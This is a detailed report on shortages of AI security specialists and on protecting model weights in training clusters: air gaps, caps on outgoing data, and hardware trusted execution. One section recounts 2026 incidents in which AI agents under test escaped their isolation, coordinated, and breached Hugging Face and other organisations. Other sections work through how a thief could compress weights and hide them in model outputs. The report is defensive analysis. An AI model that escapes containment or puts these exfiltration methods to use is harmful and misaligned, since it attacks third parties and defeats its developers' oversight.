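In 2022, Ladish and Heim argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that developers of very advanced AI would probably face some of the world's most capable state hackers, and that protection at the time was insufficient. Their argument is about how much effort the danger calls for, so it bears on scarcity relative to harm rather than on vacancies.

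The claim reached a wider audience through career advice. Zabel and Muehlhauser had discussed their reasoning with staff at 80,000 Hours, who were already considering research into this career path. In 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* placed the work among the most valuable careers the organisation had studied. Most of its reasons were about harm from stolen AI or biotechnology and from races between developers. It added that someone who never found such a job would still have valuable skills. Its evidence of unfilled posts was that people at key organisations, particularly AI labs, often said in conversation that security roles were important but hard to fill. The article gave no figures for people or posts, and it treated information security as a single field.

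The 2026 review goes further and ranks specialisms. 80,000 Hours names four groups for which demand is most acute: specialists in infrastructure security, specialists in verification, specialists in hardware, and the rare people who combine deep security experience with an understanding of modern machine-learning systems. Cryptography appears only in a separate list of especially valuable skills, alongside knowledge of national security, hardware security, network security, threat modelling and red-teaming (attacking a system in order to test it). The review therefore does not support the idea that cryptographers are among the scarcest specialists. Neither list includes personnel security or supply-chain security.

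The review is labelled an in-depth investigation, but it gives no vacancy figures, headcounts or interviews to support the ranking. Career advisers talk to both employers and job-seekers, so their impression is some evidence. But an outsider cannot check that impression, or tell whether "most acute" refers to unfilled posts, rare skills or the size of the danger.

The review is also unclear about the shortage of people who combine security and machine-learning skills. It says that most roles require little or no knowledge of AI at the start, and that security professionals can teach themselves what they need. If that is right, the shortage could shrink soon after more experienced security staff move into the field. Security experience clearly takes years to gain, but the review does not estimate how long it takes to acquire a "real understanding" of machine-learning systems, which presumably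 means more than this basic knowledge.

### How many people work on each problem?

Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, counted people instead of jobs. She identified the main kinds of security work that could reduce global catastrophic risk, listed the organisations doing each, and estimated how many people at each organisation contributed to relevant projects. She left out work that relies heavily on machine-learning research. She finished the survey after July 2025, since she mentions the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. She calls the survey relatively shallow and says it reflects her own opinion, not Coefficient Giving's official position.

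Chaver recommends that more people work on five neglected problems: keeping models confidential and unaltered, preventing misuse by controlling who may use them, verifying what large computing facilities are doing, getting useful work from AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and dealing with rogue deployments. In a rogue deployment, an AI system runs without its developer's authorisation.

She estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced this work with extreme risks in mind. Many do it only part-time, so she puts the total at 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, or a third to a half of each person's time on average.

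The table below combines Chaver's counts with the professional backgrounds in *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, which covers nearly the same problems. Her own table gives examples of the work for each count, and these examples are the basis for matching counts to problems here.

| Problem | Contributors | Relevant backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and algorithms | 30–40 | Building SL5 environments, writing standards, auditing high-risk sites, securing data centres and AI hardware |
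| Tampering with models | 30–50 | Securing sensitive development environments, training pipelines, backdoor research, insider threats |
| Misuse of models, including stolen or open ones | 2–10 | Research on preventing misuse, data-centre supply chains and management software, chips and firmware |
| Verifying how computing power is used | 20–30 | Data-centre and hardware security, low-level AI workloads, intelligence work |
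| Using untrusted AI systems | 5–15 | Security architecture, protocol design, offensive security, formal verification |
| Rogue deployments | 1–5 | Offensive security, global networks, threat tracking and emergency response |

The theft and tampering rows together make up the first of the five problems. The six ranges add up to 88–150, and their midpoint of 119 agrees with Chaver's total of about 120, which suggests the matching is right.

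The agreement also suggests that she reached her total by adding up the rows. If so, she double-counted anyone who works on two problems, and the true number of people is lower. But she says she probably missed independent and non-public research. Much of the work on protecting weights happens inside companies that don't discuss it, so her figure for theft could be far too low. It also can't include everyone who guards frontier developers' systems, since the developers have advertised far more security posts than that. It is best read as a rough count of the people improving the methods.

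By headcount, the scarcest areas are misuse, untrusted AI and rogue deployments, which differs slightly from the list 80,000 Hours gives. Each has fewer contributors than compliance verification, which has only 20 to 30 even though it might have to support a treaty between great powers. People working on untrusted AI and rogue deployments need a mixture of skills, such as offensive security and security architecture, that don't fit neatly under infrastructure, hardware or verification.

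These small counts may already be out of date. EA Forum's *Information security* topic page includes a July 2026 post titled "OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company" and a September 2026 post announcing that the research organisation Apollo Research is hiring for security and control work. Chaver thought it highly unlikely that anyone outside the AI safety community would work on rogue AI. The attack may have changed that, but two forum posts are not enough to show how many people have started working on rogue AI.

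### The areas with more people

Chaver counted about 200 people working on AI red-teaming, more than on her five neglected problems combined. She estimated that 150 to 200 people work on protecting critical infrastructure, and another 150 to 200 on what she calls epistemic security, such as watermarks that identify AI-generated material. Another 120 to 150 were securing code written by AI, and 70 to 80 were testing how well AI systems can hack. She considers red-teaming, the hacking tests and critical infrastructure important but relatively well supplied with money, people and attention.

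Her list reflects where she expected people to be lacking as well as where they were lacking at the time. Her table shows 5 to 10 people working on how to recognise and report incidents, apparently ones in which AI carries out a cyberattack. That is fewer than for most of her neglected problems, but she left this work off the list because she expected work on AI's hacking abilities to attract more government and industry money anyway.

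80,000 Hours lists red-teaming among its especially valuable skills, while Chaver does not recommend it as a priority. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because 80,000 Hours is describing a skill and Chaver a field. 80,000 Hours values people who can test any defence by attacking it, including the defences around model weights and the tools for verification. Chaver's 200 people work specifically on AI red-teaming. She also wants organisations that build new defences to have attackers as skilled as a state's hackers, because otherwise nobody will know whether the defences hold. People who can test a secure cluster by trying to break into it may therefore be scarce even if people who write prompts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards are not.

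The case for sending more people to a problem because few work on it depends on how much each additional person achieves. If progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, the next person's contribution is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number already there. In that case, someone who joins the five or fewer people working on rogue deployments would add at least 40 times as much progress as someone who joins the 200 in red-teaming. Red-teaming would have to be at least 40 times as important for the two choices to be equally good.

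But the formula may exaggerate the value of joining a very small field. The first few people may spend years working out what the problem is, and a newcomer has nobody to learn from. There may also be nowhere to work. Chaver expects progress to come in three steps: a policy research organisation defines a problem, a technical organisation develops a solution, and the industry or a regulator adopts it. She found that several policy research organisations could take on more people, but that there were often no technical organisations outside the AI companies. Where there are none, someone would have to start one before anyone could work there.

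Chaver gives the example of verifying where chips are located, an idea that followed most of this route. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy promoted it, the US government mentioned it in the AI Action Plan, and Nvidia later developed it as a feature. A few people can therefore have a large effect if their idea reaches a company able to build it.

### Which people does Chaver say are missing?

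Chaver counted by problem and not by specialism, so her figures do not show how many hardware security specialists or cryptographers there are. A hardware specialist might work on theft, misuse or verification, and her table would not distinguish that person from a policy researcher on the same project. For specialisms, the relevant evidence is her list of the people the field most needs:

- mid-career security engineers from frontier AI developers, national security, or hyperscalers (companies that run cloud data centres on a very large scale)
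- people who have worked in depth with machine-learning systems, especially on infrastructure, systems and hardware
- people who can argue effectively for better security in government or industry, including by writing standards.

She also describes formal verification experts, academic security researchers and entrepreneurs as useful. She thinks formal verification could be a promising way to reach very high security. Academic researchers could help design secure mechanisms, but they are not always easy to fit into a project that has to deliver something usable.

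Like 80,000 Hours, this list includes infrastructure, hardware and the combination of security with machine learning. Unlike 80,000 Hours, it also includes advocates and standards writers, who may not be security specialists. Chaver found few technical standards ready to put into legislation, so a proven defence might go unused because nobody had written a rule requiring it.

The backgrounds listed in *Key problems in AI infrastructure* suggest the same conclusion. Data centre and hardware experience are each relevant to three of the six problems, and offensive security is relevant to two. Insider threats, supply chains and formal verification are each listed once. Cryptography is not listed, although one suggested project, a way to prove that a declared computation complies with an agreement, might well require it. The article is too close to Chaver's list to be independent evidence, and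 its lists are not exhaustive. Still, they help explain why hardware ranks so high without a headcount of its own, because a shortage of hardware specialists would slow work on several problems at once.

### What job adverts show

Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 adverts from 540 organisations for work in AI safety and security. Each advert has one or more tags for the main skills required. Information security was a tag on 683 of them (18.7%), fewer than research, policy, software engineering or operations.

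Demand for information security was much higher at AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek placed 645 of the adverts, and 314 of these (48.7%) had the information security tag, compared with about 12% of adverts from all other employers on the board. It was the most common skill at the six developers, ahead of software engineering (39.2%) and research (37.1%), but was not among the three most common at non-governmental organisations or public institutions. Anthropic alone placed 253 adverts, but its share for information security was similar, at 45.5%, so one company's hiring does not explain the result.

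This is the best numerical evidence of employers' demand for security staff in this field. It also suggests that demand has grown faster than Zabel and Muehlhauser expected in 2019, when they thought it only plausible that there would be more than 75 roles within ten years. The comparison is loose because they were forecasting roles focused on global catastrophic risk, while a job at an AI company may involve ordinary corporate security.

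However, the jobs on the board are not a representative sample. Its staff choose adverts they consider valuable for reducing risk, and 80,000 Hours had made information security a priority path at about the time the data begin. The staff may therefore have listed more security jobs because they already believed there was a shortage. A large AI company also hires salespeople, accountants and product engineers, and most of those jobs would not qualify for the board. The 48.7% figure therefore does not mean that nearly half of the developers' recruitment is for security.

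An advert also shows only that an employer wanted to hire, not how hard the post was to fill. A security post filled in a week may leave the same record as one that stays open for a year. One advert may cover several posts, several adverts may refer to the same post, and some employers recruit without advertising. Senior posts, which Chaver and 80,000 Hours care most about, are probably the most likely to be missing from the adverts.

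The board is a weak guide to which specialism is shortest, mainly because it has one tag for all of information security. A firmware expert, a cryptographer and an insider-threat investigator would all come under it. The only clue comes from combinations of tags. Of the 683 security adverts, 231 (about a third) also called for software engineering, and at the AI developers the proportion was 41%. This fits the demand for security engineers who build systems themselves, which is close to infrastructure security, but it is not proof, since someone can write good security software without having worked in a data centre.

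### What employers say in interviews

Two organisations that train people for AI safety have interviewed employers, and neither reports a shortage of any particular security specialism. MATS Research, which runs research fellowships, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviews were mostly about technical AI safety research, and less about policy. The interviewer, John Teichman, presents the results as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

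Teichman found that many talented junior researchers want to enter the field, but that organisations have too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before quality suffers. Organisations therefore select very strictly, prefer people who can work alone from the start, and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. Several organisations expected AI tools to make this worse for juniors, because experienced engineers are better at noticing when AI has written bad code. Some larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

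BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, spoke to more than ten hiring managers at research, policy and communications organisations with fewer than 50 staff each. These employers cannot match the salaries of large technology companies. They wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. BlueDot's article describes typical profiles for engineers and for leads in research, communications and policy, but none for security.

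Security specialists could still be scarce despite these findings. Neither group of interviews was designed to study security, and small research organisations are not the main employers of people who protect data centres. Think tanks and research groups will probably name researchers, managers and policy experts when asked what they lack. The interviews are better evidence about seniority. 80,000 Hours also describes AI security as having far more junior than senior staff, and Chaver asks for mid-career engineers. The shortage may well be of experienced people across several specialisms, in which case training more beginners would do little to relieve it at first.

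That fits scarcity in the sense that few people can do the work, but it could also come from employers' circumstances. A company with enough senior staff can train a good network engineer to specialise in AI clusters within a few years. A company without them has to hire someone who already knows the job, and will report a shortage even if there are many network engineers who could be trained.

### How strong is the evidence for each specialism?

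The sources agree partly because they are connected. Zabel and Muehlhauser worked for Coefficient Giving under its earlier name, and Chaver works there now. MATS Research thanks Coefficient Giving for its donations. 80,000 Hours heard the argument from Zabel and Muehlhauser in 2019, runs the job board, and refers readers of its 2026 review to Coefficient Giving for grants. An early impression could have spread among these organisations and then been mistaken for independent confirmation.

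Some of them also benefit if readers believe that demand is high. BlueDot ends its article by recommending its own course, and MATS asks for donations in its report. This does not make their findings wrong, and people outside this community have had little reason to study the question. Chaver also said that several areas of AI security were not a top priority for adding people, although she considers them important. Someone who only wanted to promote the field would have been less likely to say so.

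The most useful missing evidence is data on vacancies by specialism. None of these sources reports how long a hardware security post stays open compared with a cryptography post, how many qualified people apply, or whether the employer had to raise the salary. AI developers must have this information in their own recruitment records. Without it, the ranking and the grades in the table are judgements based mainly on the opinions of a few informed people, with some support from rough counts of related quantities.

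| Specialism | Evidence that it is scarce | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | 80,000 Hours and Chaver both put it near the top. Developers advertise many security posts, though the tags do not separate this specialism. | Moderate |
| Compliance verification | 80,000 Hours puts it near the top, and Chaver counts 20–30 contributors. No data on unfilled posts. | Moderate for few people working on it, weak for unfilled posts |
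| Hardware security | 80,000 Hours and Chaver both name it, and it is relevant to half of the neglected problems. No headcount or vacancy data. | Weak to moderate |
| Security combined with machine learning | 80,000 Hours and Chaver both ask for it. Security staff may be able to learn some of the machine learning quickly. | Weak to moderate |
| Formal verification | Chaver lists it as useful, not as one of the main gaps. | Weak |
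| Cryptography | 80,000 Hours lists it as valuable, not as one of the most acute shortages. | Weak |
| Personnel security | Experience with insider threats is relevant to one of the neglected problems. | Very weak |
| Supply-chain security | Experience with data-centre supply chains is relevant to one of the neglected problems. | Very weak |

A weak grade means that none of these sources has shown a shortage, but there may still be one. Personnel security is the clearest example. Researchers, funders and career advisers rarely hire people who vet staff or investigate spies, so they might not notice if a developer was struggling to find them.

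## What is infrastructure security needed for, and why is it hard to staff?

The evidence of a shortage is better for infrastructure security than for most specialisms, but job adverts and advisers' opinions do not explain why the posts would be hard to fill. Banks, shops and governments run data centres, and many people know how to protect them. If a training cluster were just a larger data centre, frontier AI developers could recruit from this workforce and the shortage would probably be brief.

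### How a training cluster differs from an ordinary data centre

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered SP 800-239. It divides an AI data centre into four zones. Accelerators train and run models in the computing zone, and the storage zone holds data and finished models. The access zone handles requests from outside. Administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor everything else.

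Ordinary data centres mainly exchange data with the outside world. Their security engineers put firewalls and inspection tools where traffic enters and leaves, and divide the interior into segments so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the next. In a training cluster, most traffic stays inside. Each accelerator calculates how the weights should change based on its share of the data, and must exchange these adjustments, called gradients, with the others before the next step can begin. Many clusters also let one machine read or write another's memory directly, bypassing the operating system, where security software usually runs.

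If 20,000 accelerators each send 400 gigabits a second during an exchange, a company would need 8,000 devices that can each check 1,000 gigabits a second to inspect all the traffic. Each device would also add a small delay, which would hold up thousands of accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by a US think tank, concludes that this internal traffic makes segmentation and inspection less useful, and that monitoring techniques from office networks may be infeasible at such speeds. At 400 gigabits a second, a model of 8 trillion bits passes from one machine to another in 20 seconds. Clusters routinely move weights between machines, so an intruder's copy may not stand out until it leaves the building.

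Management controllers are another weak point. Each server contains a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators remotely restart the machine, change its startup settings and update its firmware (the low-level software built into hardware). The controller works independently of the server's operating system, so an attacker who takes it over can control the server without touching the software that staff normally watch. Ordinary servers have these controllers too, but a training cluster has thousands of similar machines working on one job, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management systems can spread to all of them. It recommends treating the management network as the most sensitive in the facility and protecting it accordingly.

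Network cards, storage controllers and accelerators also have their own firmware. According to Guo and Tomlinson, malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a replaced disk. Wiping a server the way an office IT department wipes an infected laptop may therefore leave the malware in place. Only a few companies make the specialised hardware, so one flaw can affect much of a cluster, and a developer has limited power to demand changes.

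Keeping the cluster running creates some of the security problems. Hardware in large AI data centres fails every day, sometimes every hour, and a single failure can halt a training run that lasts for weeks. Developers therefore save frequent snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume the run. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, so the people and programs that can restore a run may be able to steal the model.

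Some defective chips produce wrong results without reporting an error, a problem that Guo and Tomlinson call silent data corruption. An engineer who investigates a disappointing training run therefore has to consider faulty chips and programming mistakes as well as sabotage. Shutting down a cluster of 20,000 accelerators for a day to investigate would cost $960,000 if each accelerator costs $2 an hour, and the alarm may be false.

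The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of an AI training cluster, and found many of their measures useful and some fundamental. But the standards were not designed for AI training. For example, they do not treat checkpoints as critical assets, and they rely on inspection points that do not exist in the fast networks between accelerators. Developers therefore have to treat their clusters as ordinary data centres or improvise their own rules. The Foundation considered only single-owner training clusters, and expects shared clusters and public services to be more complicated.

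Guo and Tomlinson also found no established standards for AI data centres. Their draft, which was open for public comment until 25 September 2026, is meant to prepare for guidelines and makes only basic recommendations. It does not cover the building, power and cooling, suppliers or staff.

### The SL5 network

The SL5 Standard relies more on limiting what any intruder could take than on spotting one among all this traffic. Its outermost measure is an air gap, meaning the network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can still cover several data centres and offices. Thiergart and colleagues require the links between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic.

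Customers cannot reach a model on this network, so a developer that wants to sell access to it has to run a copy elsewhere. A thief could try to steal that copy instead.

The network contains smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves, which hold the most capable models. Only work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training a model, running it or studying its internal workings, takes place there. Researchers work in the wider network and send requests to the enclave. AI models also run their experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments. An attacker who takes over a researcher's computer might be able to query the model, but could not simply copy its weights.

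Enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. This could slow research considerably, because researchers who are used to running a program a minute after changing it would have to wait for approval. The checks also have to cover combinations of programs, since an attacker might leak data through a series of harmless-looking operations. Existing accelerators cannot prevent such leaks by themselves.

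The last barrier is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Because hardware enforces the limit, an intruder who controls the software inside cannot raise it.

This design conflicts with the way some companies now train models. A single site may not have enough power and cooling for the largest training runs, so developers spread them over several. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train a model together. Under the SL5 design, each enclave must be in one building and cannot have a network link to another enclave. Part of the difficulty is that a full set of gradients contains one number for each of the model's parameters, or weights, so without compression it can be as large as the model itself. A link slow enough to prevent theft of the model would then also be too slow for training it across two sites.

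Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange gradients once a day on encrypted disks, but they call this speculative. They list the security of long-distance links among their main open questions. If nobody finds a good answer, a developer may have to choose between the strongest protection and the largest training runs.

### What a cap on outgoing data can stop

A cap on the data leaving a data centre limits theft however the attacker gets in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network.

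A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, an attacker could copy it in about 13 minutes, which gives the security team almost no time to respond. At 1 megabit a second, copying it would take about 93 days and use the whole connection, so the model's users would notice that their answers had stopped arriving. An attacker who hid the weights in a tenth of the traffic would need about two and a half years.

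The slower rate still allows plenty of text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A cap of 1 megabit a second lets through 86.4 billion bits a day, enough for 360,000 users if they spread their requests evenly. The table applies the same calculation to the paper's estimates for images, voice and video.

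| What each user receives per day | Bits per user | Users within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 360,000 |
| The same text and one image | 12.2 million | About 7,000 |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 243 million | About 360 |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 9 |

This cap could therefore work for an internal model used by a few thousand researchers who mostly need text, but not for a popular public chatbot. Sending ten pages a day to 100 million users takes about 278 megabits a second, which is enough to transfer the whole model out in eight hours.

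A developer can also make better use of a small allowance for outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, and keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text is usually easier to compress than weights, so a defender who compresses outgoing text can set a lower cap without losing useful answers. It also proposes that the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the enclave, which would write the full text for the user.

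### When the cap fails

Compression can help the thief too. Developers need a compressed model to work well immediately, but a thief can compress it further and repair the damage later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. If the same method worked on the trillion-parameter model, an attacker with the whole 1-megabit connection would need 13 days to copy the model instead of 93.

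Compression worked much less well on a larger model. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 7 billion parameters to about 1.5 bits each, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. They retrained it on only a twentieth as much text as the smaller model, so a thief who used more might do better. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters could shrink by a factor of 160, but they measured only how closely its compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test whether the model still worked. A developer should probably allow for strong compression when it sets a cap, but these experiments do not show that a frontier model would still be useful after being compressed this far.

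Brown and colleagues also calculate how long a hidden theft would take. In their scenario, the attacker has already broken into the server, and hides pieces of the model in answers to accounts that the attacker controls. The number of days is

*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*),

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume a model the size of GPT-4 with 28.8 trillion bits, 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth. If the accounts receive only text, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and about 188 days if the attacker compresses the model 32 times. If each account also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and less than four days.

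They then assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the attack each day. For text alone, the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed rises from about 0.25% without compression to 83% with it. This part of the model is crude, because it gives the defender the same daily chance of noticing a slow theft as a fast one. It still shows that a cap only delays a theft, so the delay has to be long enough for the company's monitoring to catch it.

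A bandwidth limit protects small models less well. At 1 megabit a second, a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be copied out in about 22 hours. The same limit is too low for large outputs, such as a single video stream at 5 megabits a second. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and call for other measures where it is not. They have not yet said what the limit should be. A limit also does little to protect an algorithmic insight that fits into a few lines of code, and it cannot stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

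Other defences can make the allowance harder to misuse. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mainly proposes verifying that answers come from the model, which leaves less room for hidden data. It also recommends letting a message leave only in reply to a request, and checking who sends the requests. Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress, but gained only 3–10%. They had more success with a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made. The watermark survived some further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately, and it can only help trace a model after the theft.

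### What Anthropic has built

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. It called them more experimental than its other new measures, most of which followed established practice. Even loose limits were useful, because setting them forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic hoped to eventually make the limits low enough that stealing a model unnoticed would be very difficult. It did not publish the rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the limits would delay a theft.

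Anthropic also saw the limits as a step towards isolated networks, which have proved harder. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to imitate the company's main research work under extreme security on a very small scale, with isolated networks and only limited remote connections. In May 2026, the company postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September to put the people and money into more general security improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

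By October 2026, Anthropic had made more progress than this suggested. Its updated Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff had built prototype environments and were running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. The company did not say how large that loss was. It planned to run some models for use in isolated environments "in the near future", but had not focused on comparable physical protection.

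Running a finished model in isolation is probably easier than doing research there, because requests and answers follow a fixed pattern while researchers keep changing their code. The update therefore does not show whether a whole research programme could work behind an air gap. It is also Anthropic's own account, and the company removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers.

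The same update describes a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built it mainly to detect a model that someone has secretly altered. While building it, the company began signing all the model inputs and outputs in its internal traffic, which exposed one very rare, harmless fault.

### AI agents that left their test environments

Isolation also has to hold against the AI systems inside. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged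 more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

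OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

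Anthropic later resumed the external tests with new security requirements for the organisations that run them. *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, an article on the compliance blog Captain Compliance, explains that outside testing adds a security boundary. Anthropic may own the model while another organisation runs the network around it. Either can make a mistake that lets the model out, and each may assume that the other has checked.

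These incidents are good evidence that isolation and configuration can fail at companies with large security budgets. They are weaker evidence of a staff shortage, because haste or underestimating the agents' abilities could have caused the same mistakes. OpenAI's delay in identifying its own agents also points to a problem with monitoring, which more staff would not necessarily have solved.

A cap designed to protect weights would have done little here. If the 70,000 messages and files had averaged 2 kilobytes, they could all have passed through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about 19 minutes. To contain such agents, a developer has to remove every route to the outside or strictly control where each one leads. An air gap is the most thorough way to do this, but agents often need software or information from the internet, so staff would have to check copies and bring them inside.

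### Which experience does the work need?

Chaver's list of missing people includes those with backgrounds at hyperscalers, in AI infrastructure and in national security. She does not explain in detail what each background contributes, but the design of a secure cluster gives a fairly clear idea.

People from hyperscalers know how to run huge numbers of servers without relying on anyone to look after each one. They have replaced faulty firmware across a whole fleet and kept management networks separate from everything else. AI cluster engineers know what traffic a training run needs and how much computing time a security measure would use up. They can tell whether a new network rule will block an intruder or just stop the accelerators from exchanging gradients. People who have run classified networks know how to move data across an air gap. They have also seen how staff behave when they cannot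 use the internet, including which rules they follow and which they quietly work around.

There are plausible reasons why each kind of experience is rare. Only a few companies run data centres on this scale, and they want to keep the people who know how to do it. Training clusters with tens of thousands of accelerators are recent. Someone can learn to defend a website with a laptop and free software, but has to work for a company with a large cluster to see how it behaves under load. Work on classified networks usually requires a government clearance, and people who leave it cannot freely describe what they built. We cannot infer from these reasons how many suitable people there are.

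A developer can put a cloud engineer, a cluster engineer and someone from a classified network on the same team instead of finding one person with all three kinds of experience. But their decisions depend on each other. To set a cap on outgoing data, for example, the team has to know how large the model is, how far a thief could compress it, how much output researchers need and how quickly the company would notice an attack. So at least one person has to understand enough of each subject to recognise when a colleague's assumption is wrong.

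The lack of standards makes highly experienced engineers more important. An engineer with a few years' experience can apply a good checklist, but writing one takes people who have seen large systems fail. This may explain why employers ask for senior staff. It also suggests that the shortage could ease once NIST or the SL5 Task Force produces detailed guidance that less experienced people can follow.

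Developers could also rent clusters from hyperscale cloud companies, which already employ many of the people needed. The cloud company then looks after the building, the servers and the management network, which solves part of the problem. However, the developer has to trust the cloud company with access to machines that hold its weights, and the cloud company has to trust the developer's code. Guo and Tomlinson add the users, who want to keep their data private from both, and call this a three-way "trust dilemma". A developer that rents still needs people who can judge whether the cloud company's protection is good enough.

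Some developers are taking over infrastructure work that cloud providers used to do for them. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for the security of its computing platform, because it was building more data centres of its own and running more software directly on the hardware. This shift may raise the total demand for infrastructure specialists even if the number of accelerators stays the same.

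The available evidence does not show whether Anthropic struggles to find these specialists. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, just inside the 5–10% its own standard called for. A year later, it delayed the isolated-network project to put more resources into other security work. Anthropic may be unable to hire enough specialists, or it may have decided how much to spend on security and be choosing between projects.

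Chaver points out that outside organisations developing security tools also need advice from people inside AI companies, because a tool that looks sensible from outside may be unusable in a real cluster. The people who could give that advice are often the ones those companies are trying hardest to keep.

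## Why does AI hardware need security specialists years in advance?

Air gaps and caps on outgoing data make it hard to get a stolen model out of a data centre, but they do not stop someone inside from reading or altering the model. An attacker who controls the server running the model, or can open its case, may reach the weights. Only the hardware can reliably prevent this, and its designers make most of the important decisions years before the server arrives.

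### Why software cannot protect weights in use

A developer can encrypt weights on a disk and as they cross a network, but an accelerator has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. The weights normally reach the accelerator through the host, the server's main processor and the software running on it. Guo and Tomlinson explain that the accelerator then keeps them in high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the chip.

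*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, reports that transfers between host and accelerator are unencrypted. The weights also fill large, continuous stretches of memory, and the software reads them repeatedly in a predictable order, which helps a thief recognise them. The paper considers attacks by another customer on the same infrastructure, someone who controls an accelerator on the same fast network, and someone who attaches a device to the server.

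Security software on the host gives weak protection, because the operating system can normally read the memory of every program it runs. An attacker who controls the operating system can copy a decryption key or switch off a security check. *CloakLM* proposes scrambling the layout of the weights in the accelerator's memory. This could slow down a thief who sees only raw memory, but some program has to track the true layout, and an attacker who controls that program can look it up.

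Confidential computing runs work in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the host cannot access even if an attacker has administrator rights. It depends on several protections, most of which rely on the ones before them.

### What each protection stops, and what it assumes

A root of trust gives each chip an identity. During production, the chipmaker NVIDIA burns a unique private key into tiny fuses in every H100 accelerator and issues a certificate for the matching public key, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. As long as the key stays secret, nobody can pass off a software imitation as the real chip. Users also have to trust the manufacturer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a similar scheme in AMD's server processors, explains that this means trusting AMD to have put no backdoor into the silicon, to keep its root keys safe and to issue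 genuine certificates, and trusting that its security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws.

Secure boot protects that firmware by checking the manufacturer's signature when the chip starts and running only firmware that passes, so an attacker with full control of the host cannot load an altered version. Thiergart and colleagues consider this essential because the firmware implements the other protections, and malicious firmware could turn them all off. But a valid signature shows only who approved the firmware, which may still contain a mistake. Designers also have to stop attackers from loading older signed versions with known mistakes.

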